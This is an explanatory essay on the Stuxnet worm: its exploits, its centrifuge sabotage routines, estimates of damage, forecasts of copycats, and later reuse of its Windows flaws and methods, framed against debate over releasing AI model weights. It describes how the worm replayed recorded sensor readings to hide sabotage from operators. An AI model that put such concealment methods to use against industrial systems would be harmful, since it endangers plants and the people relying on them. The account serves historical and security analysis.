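# Why few attackers reused Stuxnet's code, and whether released model weights would be different

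## What was Stuxnet, and which parts of it became public?

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and it targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, reported it on 17 June 2010. Within two months, security researchers had found that it could rewrite the programs of industrial equipment. Unlike most malicious software, which steals data or money, Stuxnet interfered with the small computers that ran Iran's centrifuges, so that the centrifuges would damage themselves while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

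No government has formally claimed responsibility for Stuxnet. The common view, which ITPro's *Stuxnet is back, Iran admits* repeats, is that US and Israeli intelligence agencies built it together. The main public support for that view is David Sanger's New York Times report of 1 June 2012, which drew on officials who knew of the operation. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist whose laboratory took the worm apart in 2010, guesses in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Sanger found five to ten such officials. He was struck by their eagerness to talk and reads it as a sign that the makers did not regard the operation as a failure.

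The Stuxnet worm spread far beyond Natanz, so anyone who wanted a copy could get one, and many experts expected other attackers to use it against power stations and waterworks. Criminals did exploit some of the Windows flaws it exposed, but no publicly known attack has reused its sabotage code. The reason is relevant to a newer dispute over whether AI developers should release their model weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how an AI model behaves). Comparing the two cases requires knowing what would-be copiers of Stuxnet could obtain, and therefore how the worm worked.

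### From a Windows computer to a spinning rotor

An industrial control system is the set of computers and devices that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. Within it, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) drive the machines directly, reading sensors and setting valves or motors as their programs specify. A PLC has no screen or keyboard of its own, so engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows computer and load it onto the PLC. Stuxnet reached PLCs by infecting those Windows computers.

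Langner divides such an attack into three layers. Malware spreads through computers and networks on the IT layer and manipulates the controllers on the control system layer. The damage happens on the physical layer, where the attacker needs a weakness in the machinery to exploit. At Natanz the weakness was the centrifuge rotor, a fragile tube that spins at around 63,000 revolutions per minute.

Stuxnet crossed the IT layer using exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in software. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, the main technical report from the security company Symantec, counted four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. Exploits for flaws the software's maker does not yet know of are called zero-day exploits. The term fits a little loosely here, since a variant of the Zlob Trojan had already used one of the four in November 2008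 and a security magazine had printed details of another in April 2009. The worm also carried driver files signed with digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies, so that they would pass as legitimate software. It spread through local networks and on USB sticks until it reached a computer running Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program controllers. From there it could change the code on the controller and hide the change from anyone who looked.

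A piece of malware's payload is the part that does the intended harm, as distinct from the parts that spread and hide it. Stuxnet's payload ran on the controllers, and Langner found that it needed no zero-day exploit there because it used legitimate features of the Siemens products. Microsoft patched two flaws that Stuxnet used to spread, the one in how Windows handles shortcuts on 2 August 2010 and the printer flaw on 14 September. A vendor cannot quickly remove a feature that its customers' plants depend on, so the payload stayed useful for longer than the exploits for those flaws.

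### Two ways to break a centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier and lighter forms of uranium begin to separate. One machine separates very little, so Iran connected 164 of them in a cascade of 15 stages. Its standard model, the IR-1, was based on a European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen decades earlier, and it broke often. Iran could make centrifuges faster than they failed, so it tolerated the failures. A protection system closed the valves around any malfunctioning centrifuge and kept the others running. If the gas pressure in a stage then rose too high, an exhaust valve opened to relieve it.

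Stuxnet's older routine, the overpressure attack, turned this protection system against the plant. Somebody submitted a sample of it to VirusTotal, a shared virus-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. After taking over the controller, the routine recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the plant looked healthy from the control room. Meanwhile, it closed the valves that let gas out of the cascade, kept the exhaust valves from opening, and let new gas keep flowing in. This raised the pressure, which put more strain on the rotors. If the attack had continued unchecked, the gas could have solidified and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have investigated and probably traced the cause. Langner thinks the attackers meant to avoid this, because the code monitored pressures and centrifuge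 status so closely. He thinks they wanted the rotors to fail early, though not necessarily during the attack.

The rotor-speed attack came in 2009 and was far simpler. It targeted a different system, which set the centrifuges' speed and ran on a smaller Siemens controller. The routine raised the speed from about 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and then returned them to normal speed, which took fifty minutes in all. Rotors of this type vibrate dangerously at certain speeds, and they can crack each time they pass through those speeds while speeding up or slowing down.

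According to Langner, Stuxnet replayed false readings only during its overpressure attack. Many accounts say it did so during the rotor-speed changes, an idea his own earlier talks helped to spread. The rotor-speed routine just suspended the plant's own control program, which left the displayed speed frozen at its last value. Since the speed hardly ever changed in normal operation, the frozen number looked right. The method was crude, and Langner thinks staff could have heard the speed changes, because 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again make a noticeable sound to anyone not wearing ear protection.

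The later version of the worm still contained the overpressure routine, switched off, so anyone with a copy had both the older attack and the newer one. Langner regards this as an important lapse in the attackers' secrecy, because without the noisier 2009 code the world might never have learned of the older and much more complex attack.

### How much damage did it do?

Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm reached, and estimates of its effect rest on indirect evidence. The most useful evidence comes from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reviewed those reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. The number of installed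 centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Some time between then and late January 2010, serious problems put 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26, one section of the plant, out of service. Iran decommissioned and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time.

IR-1 centrifuges break even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year, or up to about 870 machines for a plant at that peak. Losing about 1,000 in what seems to have been a few months is well above that rate.

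It is harder to establish whether Stuxnet caused the failures. Albright and colleagues thought a bad batch of components was a possible but odd explanation, since it would not explain why the machines ran for so long before they failed. They could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of frequency converter (the power supply that sets a motor's speed) that the worm checked for before it attacked. They also noted that the speed attack might end before the rotors reached the top speed it commanded, and that the slowdown might lower the frequency by less than 200 hertz from its normal 1,064. Neighbouring module A24 showed no obvious damage.

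The code contains evidence against these doubts. The attack returned the motors to exactly 1,064 hertz. In 2008, two years before the worm came to light, an official from a government that tracked Iran's programme had given the institute the same figure as the IR-1's nominal frequency. Langner later pointed out that the pressure sensors at the ends of the cascade are numbered 16 to 21 in both the plant and the attack code. These matches leave little doubt about the target, but the attack's effect is still inferred from timing.

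Iranian officials also gave conflicting accounts. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites but that vigilance had kept it from doing harm.

Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by about two years, though he gives little argument for the figure. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar of technology and security, puts the delay at under three months. The production record fits her figure better. Natanz made low-enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than in the months before, and the gain lasted, although output stayed far below what the machines should have produced and by the summer Iran was using more gas for each unit of product.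 Iran also had about five thousand spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, when four thousand were running. Langner uses the same stockpile to argue that even destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran by no more than two years. His estimate may make more sense when measured against what Iran could have achieved with working machines and engineers who trusted their equipment, but nobody has observed that.

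### What "released code" means here

Stuxnet's developers never published its source code, although people often speak of the code as leaked or released. What became public was the binary, which spread beyond the developers' control. Source code is the text programmers write, with meaningful names and explanatory comments that a colleague can follow. A compiler turns this text into a binary, the machine-readable program, and most of what made the text easy to read is lost. Decompilation reconstructs readable code from the binary, but it cannot recover the original names and comments.

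Stuxnet became public because it spread. Falliere and colleagues traced some 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had infected in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. Langner thinks the worm more likely left Natanz with contractors, who also worked for other clients and carried their infected laptops from one supposedly closed network to the next. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape onto the internet, because an infected controller held only the payload and nothing that could carry the worm back to a laptop.

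Each of these stray copies contained the complete weapon, even on an office computer far from any centrifuge. The attackers expected the computers that program the controllers to have no internet connection, which would prevent the worm from downloading its payload later, so they packed everything the sabotage required into the program itself. Symantec alone collected 3,280 distinct samples, which fell into three variants, and any other antivirus company could also collect samples.

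Analysts then published their findings. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* runs to nearly seventy pages and covers how the worm installed itself, spread, took commands and altered controllers. In the post that accompanied the report, Symantec wrote that it had extracted all of the controller code but still did not know the ultimate target. The code was readable, but it did not include a description of the plant. Three years later, Langner's study supplied much of that description from photographs and video of the Natanz control rooms.

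The episode that looks most like a leak happened in February 2011, when Anonymous, a loose collective of politically motivated hackers, broke into the systems of HBGary, a US security company, and took data that included a Stuxnet sample. The Hacker News' *Anonymous hackers release Stuxnet worm* (2011) called the result a bombshell, a decrypted version of the worm that had crippled Iran's nuclear programme. Softpedia (2011) reported more soberly that a member of Crowdleaks, a website with roots in Anonymous, had uploaded partial code produced with a free decompiler. A contributor then added output from Hex-Rays, a decompiler that works with the standard tool of malware researchers. Within days other users had made fifteen copies of the project. The same person offered the original binary to anyone who wanted it for research.

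HBGary had a sample of the worm, as other security companies did, and it didn't need an inside connection to the worm's makers to get one. The worm had already been on tens of thousands of computers for months, so the hack exposed nothing new, and Crowdleaks added only a rough, incomplete translation. Softpedia's writer doubted that the translation would help an attacker much. It could help a reader understand what the program did, but cutting out large pieces and making them work elsewhere would be painstaking, and a programmer good enough to do that would probably do better to write a new program from the published analyses. This was one journalist's judgement in the first days after the upload, but its technical reasoning is sound.

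More than fifteen years later, a security researcher did much of the painstaking work of reconstructing Stuxnet's source code. On 9 September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github* reported that the researcher, who was unidentified, had posted the reconstruction on GitHub with instructions for building the worm. This goes much further than the 2011 fragments, because others can now modify the program and build their own versions. The researcher worked back from the published binary, and the original source code remains secret.

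It is unclear how faithful the reconstruction is, especially for the payload. The parts that spread the worm will run on an old version of Windows. But according to Tom's Hardware, a user needs the right Siemens software, and preferably the hardware, to see the payload's full effects, and few people who download the files will have either. A program can compile without errors and still do the wrong thing to a controller, so a successful build is weak evidence that the sabotage routines work as the originals did.

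It is also uncertain what part AI played. In *How the mighty have fallen*, an article published a week later on the technology site TechRadar, Amir (2026) asked whether the researcher had combined publicly available decompilations with AI. This is a plausible guess, since language models are now good at the tedious work of turning raw decompiler output into tidy source code. No publicly known attack has used the reconstruction in the three months since it appeared. That is a short time to judge by, but the binary it came from has been in circulation since 2010.

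## Who predicted that others would copy it, and on what argument?

About three months after VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet, people began predicting that others would turn it on new targets. On 26 September 2010 the New York Times quoted Melissa Hathaway, formerly the acting senior director for cyberspace on the US National Security Council staff. She thought there were "about 90 days to fix this" before some hacker began using it. Whether she was wrong depends on what she meant by "this". If she meant the Windows flaws, a criminal who used one on an unpatched computer would have proved her right, though nobody would have called that a second Stuxnet. If she meant the controllers, no known attack on them followed.

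Many of the later warnings were just as vague about who would copy what. Some people expected criminals to reuse Stuxnet's Windows exploits for theft. Others expected governments to study its methods and build their own weapons. The most alarming forecast was that groups without a state's resources would wreck power stations or waterworks. Evidence for one of these forecasts is only weak evidence for the others, because reusing a Windows exploit doesn't teach a criminal how to damage a turbine.

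### Criminals, governments and everyone else

The forecast about criminals had the best evidence from the start. When Stuxnet appeared, criminals paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a zero-day exploit, and most malware used at most one. Stuxnet used four, and Amit Yoran, a former head of cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, pointed out in Live Science's *Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran Arms Hackers with New Ideas* that criminals could now use them all. Sean-Paul Correll of the antivirus company Panda Security said in the same article that antivirus firms were already finding criminal malware that used some of the same holes. Scott Borg, who directed a non-profit group that advised government and business on cyberattacks, expected Stuxnet to gradually make criminal attacks more sophisticated and change their targets. Yoran disagreed because he thought professional criminals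 were already that good, and he said the worm would not "move the needle" much.

Langner made the clearest forecast about governments. In 2013 he counted roughly 30 nations with offensive cyber programmes, among them North Korea, Iran, Syria and Tunisia, and assumed that "every serious cyber warrior" would copy Stuxnet's techniques. This would be technique reuse, in which an attacker borrows a method but writes new code. His forecast is plausible but very hard to check, because governments were building such weapons before 2010, and a new program's use of similar principles does not prove where its programmers learned them.

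The third forecast, of physical destruction by small groups, reached Congress in December 2010 in *The Stuxnet Computer Worm*, a Congressional Research Service briefing by Kerr, Rollins and Theohary (2010). They accepted the common view that terrorists could not build such a worm at the time, but they worried about the future because the code was freely available on the internet, programmers routinely rework existing code, and criminals who already rented out networks of hijacked computers might one day rent out or sell something like Stuxnet. They also quoted William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, as saying that small groups and individuals now had the power to destroy by cyber means. Lynn said this in June 2009, a year before Stuxnet became public, so his remark is not evidence about what the worm changed.

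Clayton gave a bolder version in *Top 5 overlooked stories of 2010*, in the Christian Science Monitor. He imagined a Stuxnet clone, "retooled slightly", that could damage water, power and transport facilities. He assumed that little retooling would be needed, but retooling is the hardest part of the job.

### What officials told Congress

US homeland security officials mostly warned of direct reuse, meaning that another attacker would run or adapt Stuxnet's own code. Seán McGurk, then acting director of the department's national cybersecurity centre, told the Senate's homeland security committee on 17 November 2010 that "the underlying code could be adapted" to a broader range of control systems (McGurk 2010, *Statement for the Record*). He thought the range was broad because the same combination of Windows and Siemens equipment could be found on car assembly lines, in chemical processing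 and in the mixing of baby formula. He also feared that attackers would use public information about the code to develop variants. He added that the worm contained over 4,000 functions, about as many as some commercial software. That could as easily have reassured the senators, since a stranger would have to understand the program before adapting it.

McGurk repeated his sentence almost word for word to House subcommittees in May and July 2011, according to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity center director warns of Stuxnet copycats* (2011) and Dark Reading's *A Stuxnet Comeback* (2011). He changed November's "publicly available information" to "increasingly public information", and in May he said that copies of the code had been in circulation for some time. In July he and a colleague, Roberta Stempfley, also raised the possibility of hybrid versions that would evade antivirus software, according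 to Fox Business' *Stuxnet Computer Virus Could Mutate, Pose Bigger Threat*. But his Senate statement, the fullest of the three, did not say who the attackers would be or what they would need besides the code, so it is hard to say what would have shown he was wrong.

Michael Assante, another witness at the Senate hearing, made a more developed argument. He had been chief security officer of the body that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid. Assante (2010), in *Testimony of Michael J. Assante*, called the worm, at its worst, "a blueprint for future attackers". Many people had believed that no attacker could gather enough information about one particular plant to sabotage it, and Stuxnet had shown that a well-funded team could. Assante worried that someone with fewer means might still create havoc, or cause an accident without intending to. He doubted that the knowledge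 would stay with trained process engineers, because he had worked with general security researchers who had learned to disrupt control systems. He explained that people could learn this by getting access to working systems, experimenting with components and reading technical documents online. This first-hand evidence deserves weight, although a hostile group would also have to get the components and the access.

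Congress has repeatedly returned to the subject. In 2025, fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered, the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing, *Fully Operational*, on Stuxnet and the threats that followed it.

### Langner's argument that copying is cheap

Langner gave the fullest reasons for expecting copies, first in a June 2011 article on his company's website and then in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. He rejected the comforting inference that, because Stuxnet had been so complex and expensive, anyone who wanted a similar weapon would have to spend about as much. In 2011 he called this "complete nonsense".

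His starting point is that designing something for the first time is much harder than copying it. The first nuclear bomb took a genius like Oppenheimer and the resources of the Manhattan Project, but copying the design takes "just a bunch of engineers". He argues that Stuxnet likewise may have needed one or two geniuses, but that average engineers can understand and reproduce their work.

Langner argues that nuclear bombs are rare because fissile material is hard to get. He says rogue states and terrorists have mostly failed for lack of material, not know-how. A cyber weapon needs no such material because it is "just bits and bytes", and an attacker can deliver it within minutes. If he is right, attackers need nothing scarce to turn the published code into a new weapon. The comparison fails if they also need something as hard to get as enriched uranium, such as knowledge of the plant.

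Langner then argued that even average engineers need to do their work only once. A software team can turn their exploits into reusable modules with a point-and-click interface, which "immoral idiots and geniuses alike" could use to configure an attack. By 2011, Metasploit and Canvas, toolkits that security testers use to check whether known exploits work against a system, already included Stuxnet's Windows exploits. Langner thought the worm's methods for taking over controllers could be packaged the same way, because he believed only its instructions for damaging centrifuges were specific to one kind of plant. But the precedent covers only the Windows part, where attackers had been packaging exploits for years.

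By 2013 Langner was also arguing that Natanz was secret and one of a kind, while power stations, substations and chemical plants buy standard control systems from a handful of vendors and often set them up in nearly the same way. An engineer who knows one such plant therefore knows a good deal about the next. Langner thought attackers would do better to recruit badly paid control engineers than to teach hackers how plants work. Attackers could also use the same code against many sites and accept that it would fail at some of them, which he called trading reliability for scale.

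Copycats could also save money by not hiding their attacks. Langner estimates that "well over 50%" of Stuxnet's development cost went into disguising the sabotage as ordinary breakdowns, though he does not show how he reached the figure. Another attacker might want the victim to know about the sabotage, and might claim credit publicly. Such an attacker would also worry less about collateral damage and would not take legal advice on how to avoid it.

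Langner concedes that Stuxnet itself required a state's resources for gathering intelligence, getting into the plant and "most of all for testing". The weapon was too complex to work untested, and centrifuges respond quite differently to the attack when they are empty. He concludes that the makers must have had a test bed with a full IR-1 cascade running on real uranium hexafluoride. He accepts that this is out of reach for organised crime and terrorists. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect a sophisticated attack on a single, high-value American target in peacetime. He predicts cruder attacks on many ordinary plants instead.

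That concession weakens the claim that copying is cheap. If testing was such a large part of the original effort, a copycat with a different target could reuse the design but not the test results. Langner replies that a copycat would not need such precision, because damaging some plants out of many would be enough. This may be true, but in 2013 nobody could point to a case. His argument is also only about what attackers would be able to do, yet he predicted that sophisticated attacks of this kind would "almost definitely occur in the wake of Stuxnet". He compared the question of why America's adversaries had not yet tried one to the question of why terrorists had not flown airliners into buildings before 2001, and answered, "We simply don't know." He could not explain why three years had passed without such an attack, so he had too little basis for near certainty about the years that followed.

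Despite this objection, Langner's practical advice is reasonable even if the attacks never come. He thought it reckless to base national security on guesses about what enemies want, and wanted plants protected "just in case". He also had a product to sell, since the 2011 article recommends his firm's software for checking controllers. But Symantec sold security products too, and its staff were among the doubters.

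### How the warnings grew firmer

Later writers often repeated these claims with fewer qualifications. In December 2010, Kerr and colleagues wrote that it "may become possible" for organisations to rent or sell malware such as Stuxnet. Six days later, the Christian Science Monitor reported their briefing as a warning that terrorists could potentially buy or rent a variant from organised crime. In *Will the Stuxnet Cyber-weapon be employed against the U.S. infrastructure?*, Ty reposted that article on a national security forum and added that somebody would soon turn such capabilities on the United States. Van Dine's *After Stuxnet* (2017) cited the same article for the claim that determined adversaries "can purchase Stuxnet for a fraction of what it cost to develop", but mentioned no actual sale.

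Alexandra Van Dine of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security non-profit, thought it might "only be a matter of time" before a group used a less discriminate weapon against a nuclear power plant or a store of nuclear material. She also wrongly believed that Stuxnet's source code was public. She allowed that the need to understand nuclear engineering might continue to keep attackers out, depending on the target.

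Van Dine wrote that "experts agree" on the danger of others taking the code apart and repurposing it, quoting Langner and Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity. Clarke had told Smithsonian magazine in April 2012 that thousands of people had the worm and were "playing with it", and that a skilled programmer could change a few things and have a sophisticated weapon. Hagerott (2014), in *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers*, also predicted that variants would proliferate and that less powerful actors than states could make them. Mark Hagerott was a US Naval Academy professor and a former chief engineer of a naval nuclear plant, so his endorsement carries some weight, but he credited the point to Langner, which means that some of the apparent agreement came from a single source.

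### Who doubted it at the time

Liam O Murchu, who wrote Symantec's dossier with two others, replied to the 90-day deadline within two weeks. He told The Washington Times (2010) that a copycat would need "considerably longer". Making a control system run random code with unknown consequences is very different, he said, from making it perform the exact actions that cause physical damage. The second task takes inside knowledge of how a plant has set up its equipment, which is "very hard to come by". He still considered copycats "possible, even likely", given time and resources. His disagreement with Langner is therefore narrower than it looks, and concerns whether an attacker without that inside knowledge could still do serious harm.

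His colleague Dean Turner testified at the same Senate hearing as McGurk and Assante. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Turner (2010) said that only "a select few attackers" could produce a similar threat and that Symantec did not expect a mass of such threats to appear. He listed the worm's cost and narrow target among its weaknesses, and left open whether it would start a new generation of attacks or prove a once-in-a-decade event. But Associated Press' *Stuxnet Virus Could Target Many Industries* opened its account of the hearing by saying that attackers could modify the worm to "wreak havoc" on control systems around the world.

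The public evidence on terrorists favoured the doubters. In late 2010 somebody on al-Shamukh, a popular jihadist web forum, called for attacks on industrial control systems and mentioned Stuxnet as an example, but gave no details of how to carry them out. Inspire, the best-known jihadist magazine in English, had published nine issues by May 2012, with instructions for making bombs in a home kitchen but nothing on even rudimentary hacking. There was no public sign that any jihadist group had control equipment to practise on or had tried an attack of this kind.

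## What did other attackers reuse, and what did they leave alone?

By the time Melissa Hathaway gave her 90-day warning in September 2010, criminals had been using one of Stuxnet's Windows exploits for two months. Exploit reuse, in which an attacker uses a software flaw that Stuxnet exposed, with or without any of the worm's code, began within weeks and went on for years. Nobody has publicly documented any direct reuse of the sabotage code, even since the reconstructed source code appeared in September 2026. Technique reuse is the hardest to judge, because two programmers can arrive at the same method independently.

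### The shortcut flaw

Criminals mainly wanted CVE-2010-2568, a flaw in how Windows handles shortcuts, the small files that point to a program stored elsewhere. Windows would run an attacker's program as soon as it displayed the icon of a specially made shortcut, so a victim only had to open the folder containing the shortcut.

ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, expected imitators and set its products to look for them. *Chim Chymine* (Harley, 2010) reports that by 20 July its lab was seeing several simple worms that experimented with shortcut files. On 23 July, ten days before Microsoft's patch, the lab identified Chymine, a new program that used the shortcut flaw to install a keystroke logger. It also found an older worm whose author had added the exploit as another way to spread. Harley thought the new malware was far less sophisticated than Stuxnet and called the people behind it "bottom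 feeders" who seized on flaws others had pointed out.

Within the week, better-known criminal malware families were also using the LNK vulnerability. *LNK Vulnerability* (Sean, 2010), a post published on 26 July for the Finnish security company F-Secure, added Vobfus, Sality and Zeus to the list. The Zeus version was clumsy. It came as an email attachment posing as a Microsoft security update, and it worked only if the victim opened a password-protected file and copied part of the contents to a particular place on the disk. Sean did not expect it to have much success.

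He also noticed that the criminals were using the same basic exploit to get into computers but putting new payloads behind it. This took no understanding of centrifuges or of most of the worm. Demonstration code for the flaw was already circulating, and Harley had expected others to learn the technique from it, so some of these criminals may never have looked at Stuxnet.

Attackers kept exploiting the Windows shortcut flaw after Microsoft patched it on 2 August. *Monthly Malware Statistics* (2010), from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, recorded a significant increase in exploits of the flaw during August. Prince's *Malware Writers Targeted Patched Windows Shortcut Bug in August* (2010) reports that three of Kaspersky's twenty most common malicious programs that month depended on the flaw, ranking ninth, twelfth and seventeenth. One of them installed the latest version of Sality.

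Another of the worm's exploits spread the same way in the autumn. It used a flaw in the Windows Task Scheduler that let a program already on a computer gain higher privileges. On 20 November somebody added working code for it to a public collection of exploits, while Microsoft had no patch ready, according to eWeek's *Exploit Code for Windows Zero-Day Targeted by Stuxnet Goes Public*. In early December, Kaspersky's analysts found that TDL4, a criminal rootkit (malware that hides deep inside the operating system), was using the flaw to install itself without setting off the Windows permission prompt, as described in *TDL4 Starts Using 0-Day Vulnerability!* That was within Hathaway's ninety days, though her warning came late for the shortcut flaw.

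Spies used the shortcut flaw as well. Kaspersky's *Attacks with Exploits* lists Naikon, a Chinese-speaking group that spied on governments and businesses in the Far East, among the flaw's users. Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to governments, also built the exploit into its main product so that the spyware could copy itself through USB sticks.

### How many computers did it reach?

The shortcut flaw stayed near the top of the antivirus companies' lists for most of the decade. In a 2012 security report, Microsoft gave four successive counts for it, rising from 517,322 to 783,013. SecurityWeek's *Old Vulnerabilities Still Popular Targets for Hackers* reported that about a third of the exploit samples Hewlett-Packard's researchers discovered in 2014 targeted the flaw. The share was still 29 percent in 2015, according to a passage from Hewlett-Packard's report the next year, reproduced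 by ReversingLabs, which supplied the data.

Microsoft's figures for 2015 also put the flaw at or near the top. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Still Target Old Flaw Exploited by Stuxnet* ranks it as the most commonly targeted flaw of the year, while Help Net Security's *Exploit kits are the greatest danger for Windows users* ranks it second among the exploits that Microsoft's products blocked in the second half of the year. These rankings can both be right if the top exploit in the second one was an exploit kit, a package that criminals rent to try many flaws in turn. Kaspersky found that 27 percent of the customers who encountered any exploit in 2015 encountered one for this flaw, and 24.68 percent in 2016. Based on the company's totals, that is roughly 1.5 million people in 2015 and 1.1 million in 2016.

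According to Kaspersky's *The 0-day Vulnerability exploited by Stuxnet still threatens users* (2014), 19 million users encountered the Windows shortcut flaw that Stuxnet exploited between November 2013 and June 2014. The company warned that this did not mean a similar number of attacks. Its analysts presumed that most detections came from neglected servers where an old worm was still running. Such a worm keeps creating malicious shortcuts in a shared folder, and Kaspersky's software logs a detection each time a protected user clicks on one. About 64 percent of the detections came from computers running Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in April 2014.

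A few old worms could therefore produce very large totals without any attacker making a new decision to use the exploit. Hewlett-Packard's figures have a similar weakness, because they count distinct samples and not victims. Sality changes its code as it spreads, so one family can generate many samples. The figures are good evidence that the exploit spread widely and that many owners never patched their computers, but much weaker evidence of how many criminals adopted it. Microsoft's first fix was also incomplete, and the company closed the last route to the flaw only in March 2015.

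Even if the true figures are much lower, this is reuse on a large scale, as Sean-Paul Correll and Amit Yoran had expected in 2010. But the criminals wanted passwords and control of ordinary computers, and nothing in the figures involves a PLC.

### Duqu, Flame and Gauss came from the same circle

Several other pieces of malware shared code with Stuxnet, and people sometimes call them copies of it. The best known is Duqu, an espionage program discovered in autumn 2011 that seemed designed to collect industrial secrets related to Stuxnet's target. Researchers at Kaspersky and Symantec, working separately, concluded that the two programs came from one production line. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet cyberweapon looks to be one on a production line, researchers say* set out their evidence.

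Kaspersky found at least seven "launcher" files, which secretly put a payload on a computer and unpack it there. All seven contained identical chunks of code. Stuxnet used two and Duqu used two, and nobody knew what the other three belonged to. Kaspersky named the common platform Tilded, after the "~d" in the file names, and dated its projects to between 2007 and 2011. Liam O Murchu of Symantec said his team had seen the same timelines, dates and encryption keys, and thought one team had made both programs.

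Don Jackson of Dell SecureWorks disagreed. He accepted that the programs shared code, but thought separate groups might have used the same kit, since other aspects of the attacks didn't point to a common author. The disagreement matters for deciding who was behind Duqu, but much less for whether outsiders copied Stuxnet. The analysts thought the programmers had compiled the launchers from shared source code. Stuxnet's source code never became public, so anyone who had it, or the kit, most likely got it from the makers rather than from a stray infection.

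Stuxnet also shared code with Flame, a large espionage toolkit that researchers found in 2012. Kaspersky's analysts discovered that the 2009 version of Stuxnet contained a Flame component, so the two teams had exchanged code before the public knew of either program. Gauss, which stole banking details and watched particular people in Lebanon, Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories, shared Flame's design. *A Nine-Year Retrospective and Reflections on the Stuxnet Incident*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats Stuxnet, Duqu, Flame and Gauss as connected and says Flame gathered information that helped prepare the sabotage.

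Gauss also used the shortcut flaw in 2011, but Stuxnet was not the first worm to exploit it. Kaspersky found the exploit in Fanny, a worm built in 2008 by the Equation Group, an English-speaking espionage group that many researchers link to the US National Security Agency. Fanny carried two exploits that Stuxnet's makers added to their own worm only in June 2009 and March 2010. They got these exploits from a partner or from another team in the same organisation. Counting Duqu and its relatives as copies would make the forecasts of 2010 look far more accurate than they were, because those forecasts were about strangers reusing code that its owners had lost control of.

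### IRONGATE, a copy that worked only in a simulator

The clearest example of an apparent outsider borrowing Stuxnet's control-system methods is a program called IRONGATE. The US security company FireEye found it in the second half of 2015 while searching VirusTotal for something else, and described it in June 2016. IRONGATE manipulated one particular industrial process inside PLCSIM, the Siemens simulator engineers use to test a PLC program before loading it onto a real controller (Homan, McBride and Caldwell, 2016).

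IRONGATE replaced a library file (shared code that other programs call on) that sat between the simulated controller and the monitoring software. It then recorded five seconds of normal readings and showed them to the operator repeatedly while sending its own values to the controller. The author seems to have practised on a tutorial. The program closely matched a demonstration on a control engineer's blog, which simulated a biogas plant, and the values it altered corresponded to that demonstration's pressure and temperature.

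Homan and colleagues listed what IRONGATE had in common with Stuxnet. Both looked for a single, highly specific process and replaced library files to manipulate it. The researchers treated IRONGATE's replay of data as a new feature because they compared it only with Stuxnet's rotor-speed attack, but Stuxnet's older overpressure attack had also replayed data. FireEye dated IRONGATE's main components to September 2014, ten months after Langner published his account of the overpressure attack. IRONGATE's author could have learned the idea there, or from the many earlier articles that said Stuxnet replayed data.

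FireEye's staff doubted that Stuxnet's makers had written IRONGATE. Sean McBride told the technology site Motherboard that those makers had already developed such capabilities in real life, and his colleague Robert Caldwell did not see the sophistication he would expect from a state. *Secret malware targets critical systems that move your world* quotes Dale Peterson, a control-system security specialist, as saying, "Many predicted that attackers would learn and mimic Stuxnet techniques. They have." He called IRONGATE the first example since Stuxnet of an attack on a control system that recorded data and replayed it to the operators.

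Peterson was right that somebody had learned the method, though what they had learned was modest. Siemens confirmed that IRONGATE would not work against a standard Siemens control system and exploited no flaw in the company's products. FireEye could not establish how it would reach a plant or what would trigger it, or connect it to any group or campaign. Some of its components would not run on systems that analysts use to study malware, which made FireEye suspect a malicious purpose, but the researchers concluded that it was a test, a proof of concept or a research project. IRONGATE shows that one of Stuxnet's ideas was easy to reproduce against a simulated plant, where the author already knew every reading and nothing could break.

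### Malware built for industrial systems since Stuxnet

Attackers have used, or been ready to use, few programs against industrial sites. In 2016 Lee, the founder of the industrial security company Dragos, knew of only three that their makers had tailored to such systems: Stuxnet, Havex and BlackEnergy2. By 2024 Dragos had counted nine. Analysts have not reported Stuxnet code in any of the later ones, so this section compares their ideas.

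A group that researchers call Energetic Bear hid the Havex malware, which became public in 2014, in software downloads on the websites of industrial equipment suppliers. One module searched a victim's network for industrial devices and listed them. Havex had no means of sabotage, and spies had been mapping networks long before Stuxnet became public in 2010, so Stuxnet had no obvious influence on it.

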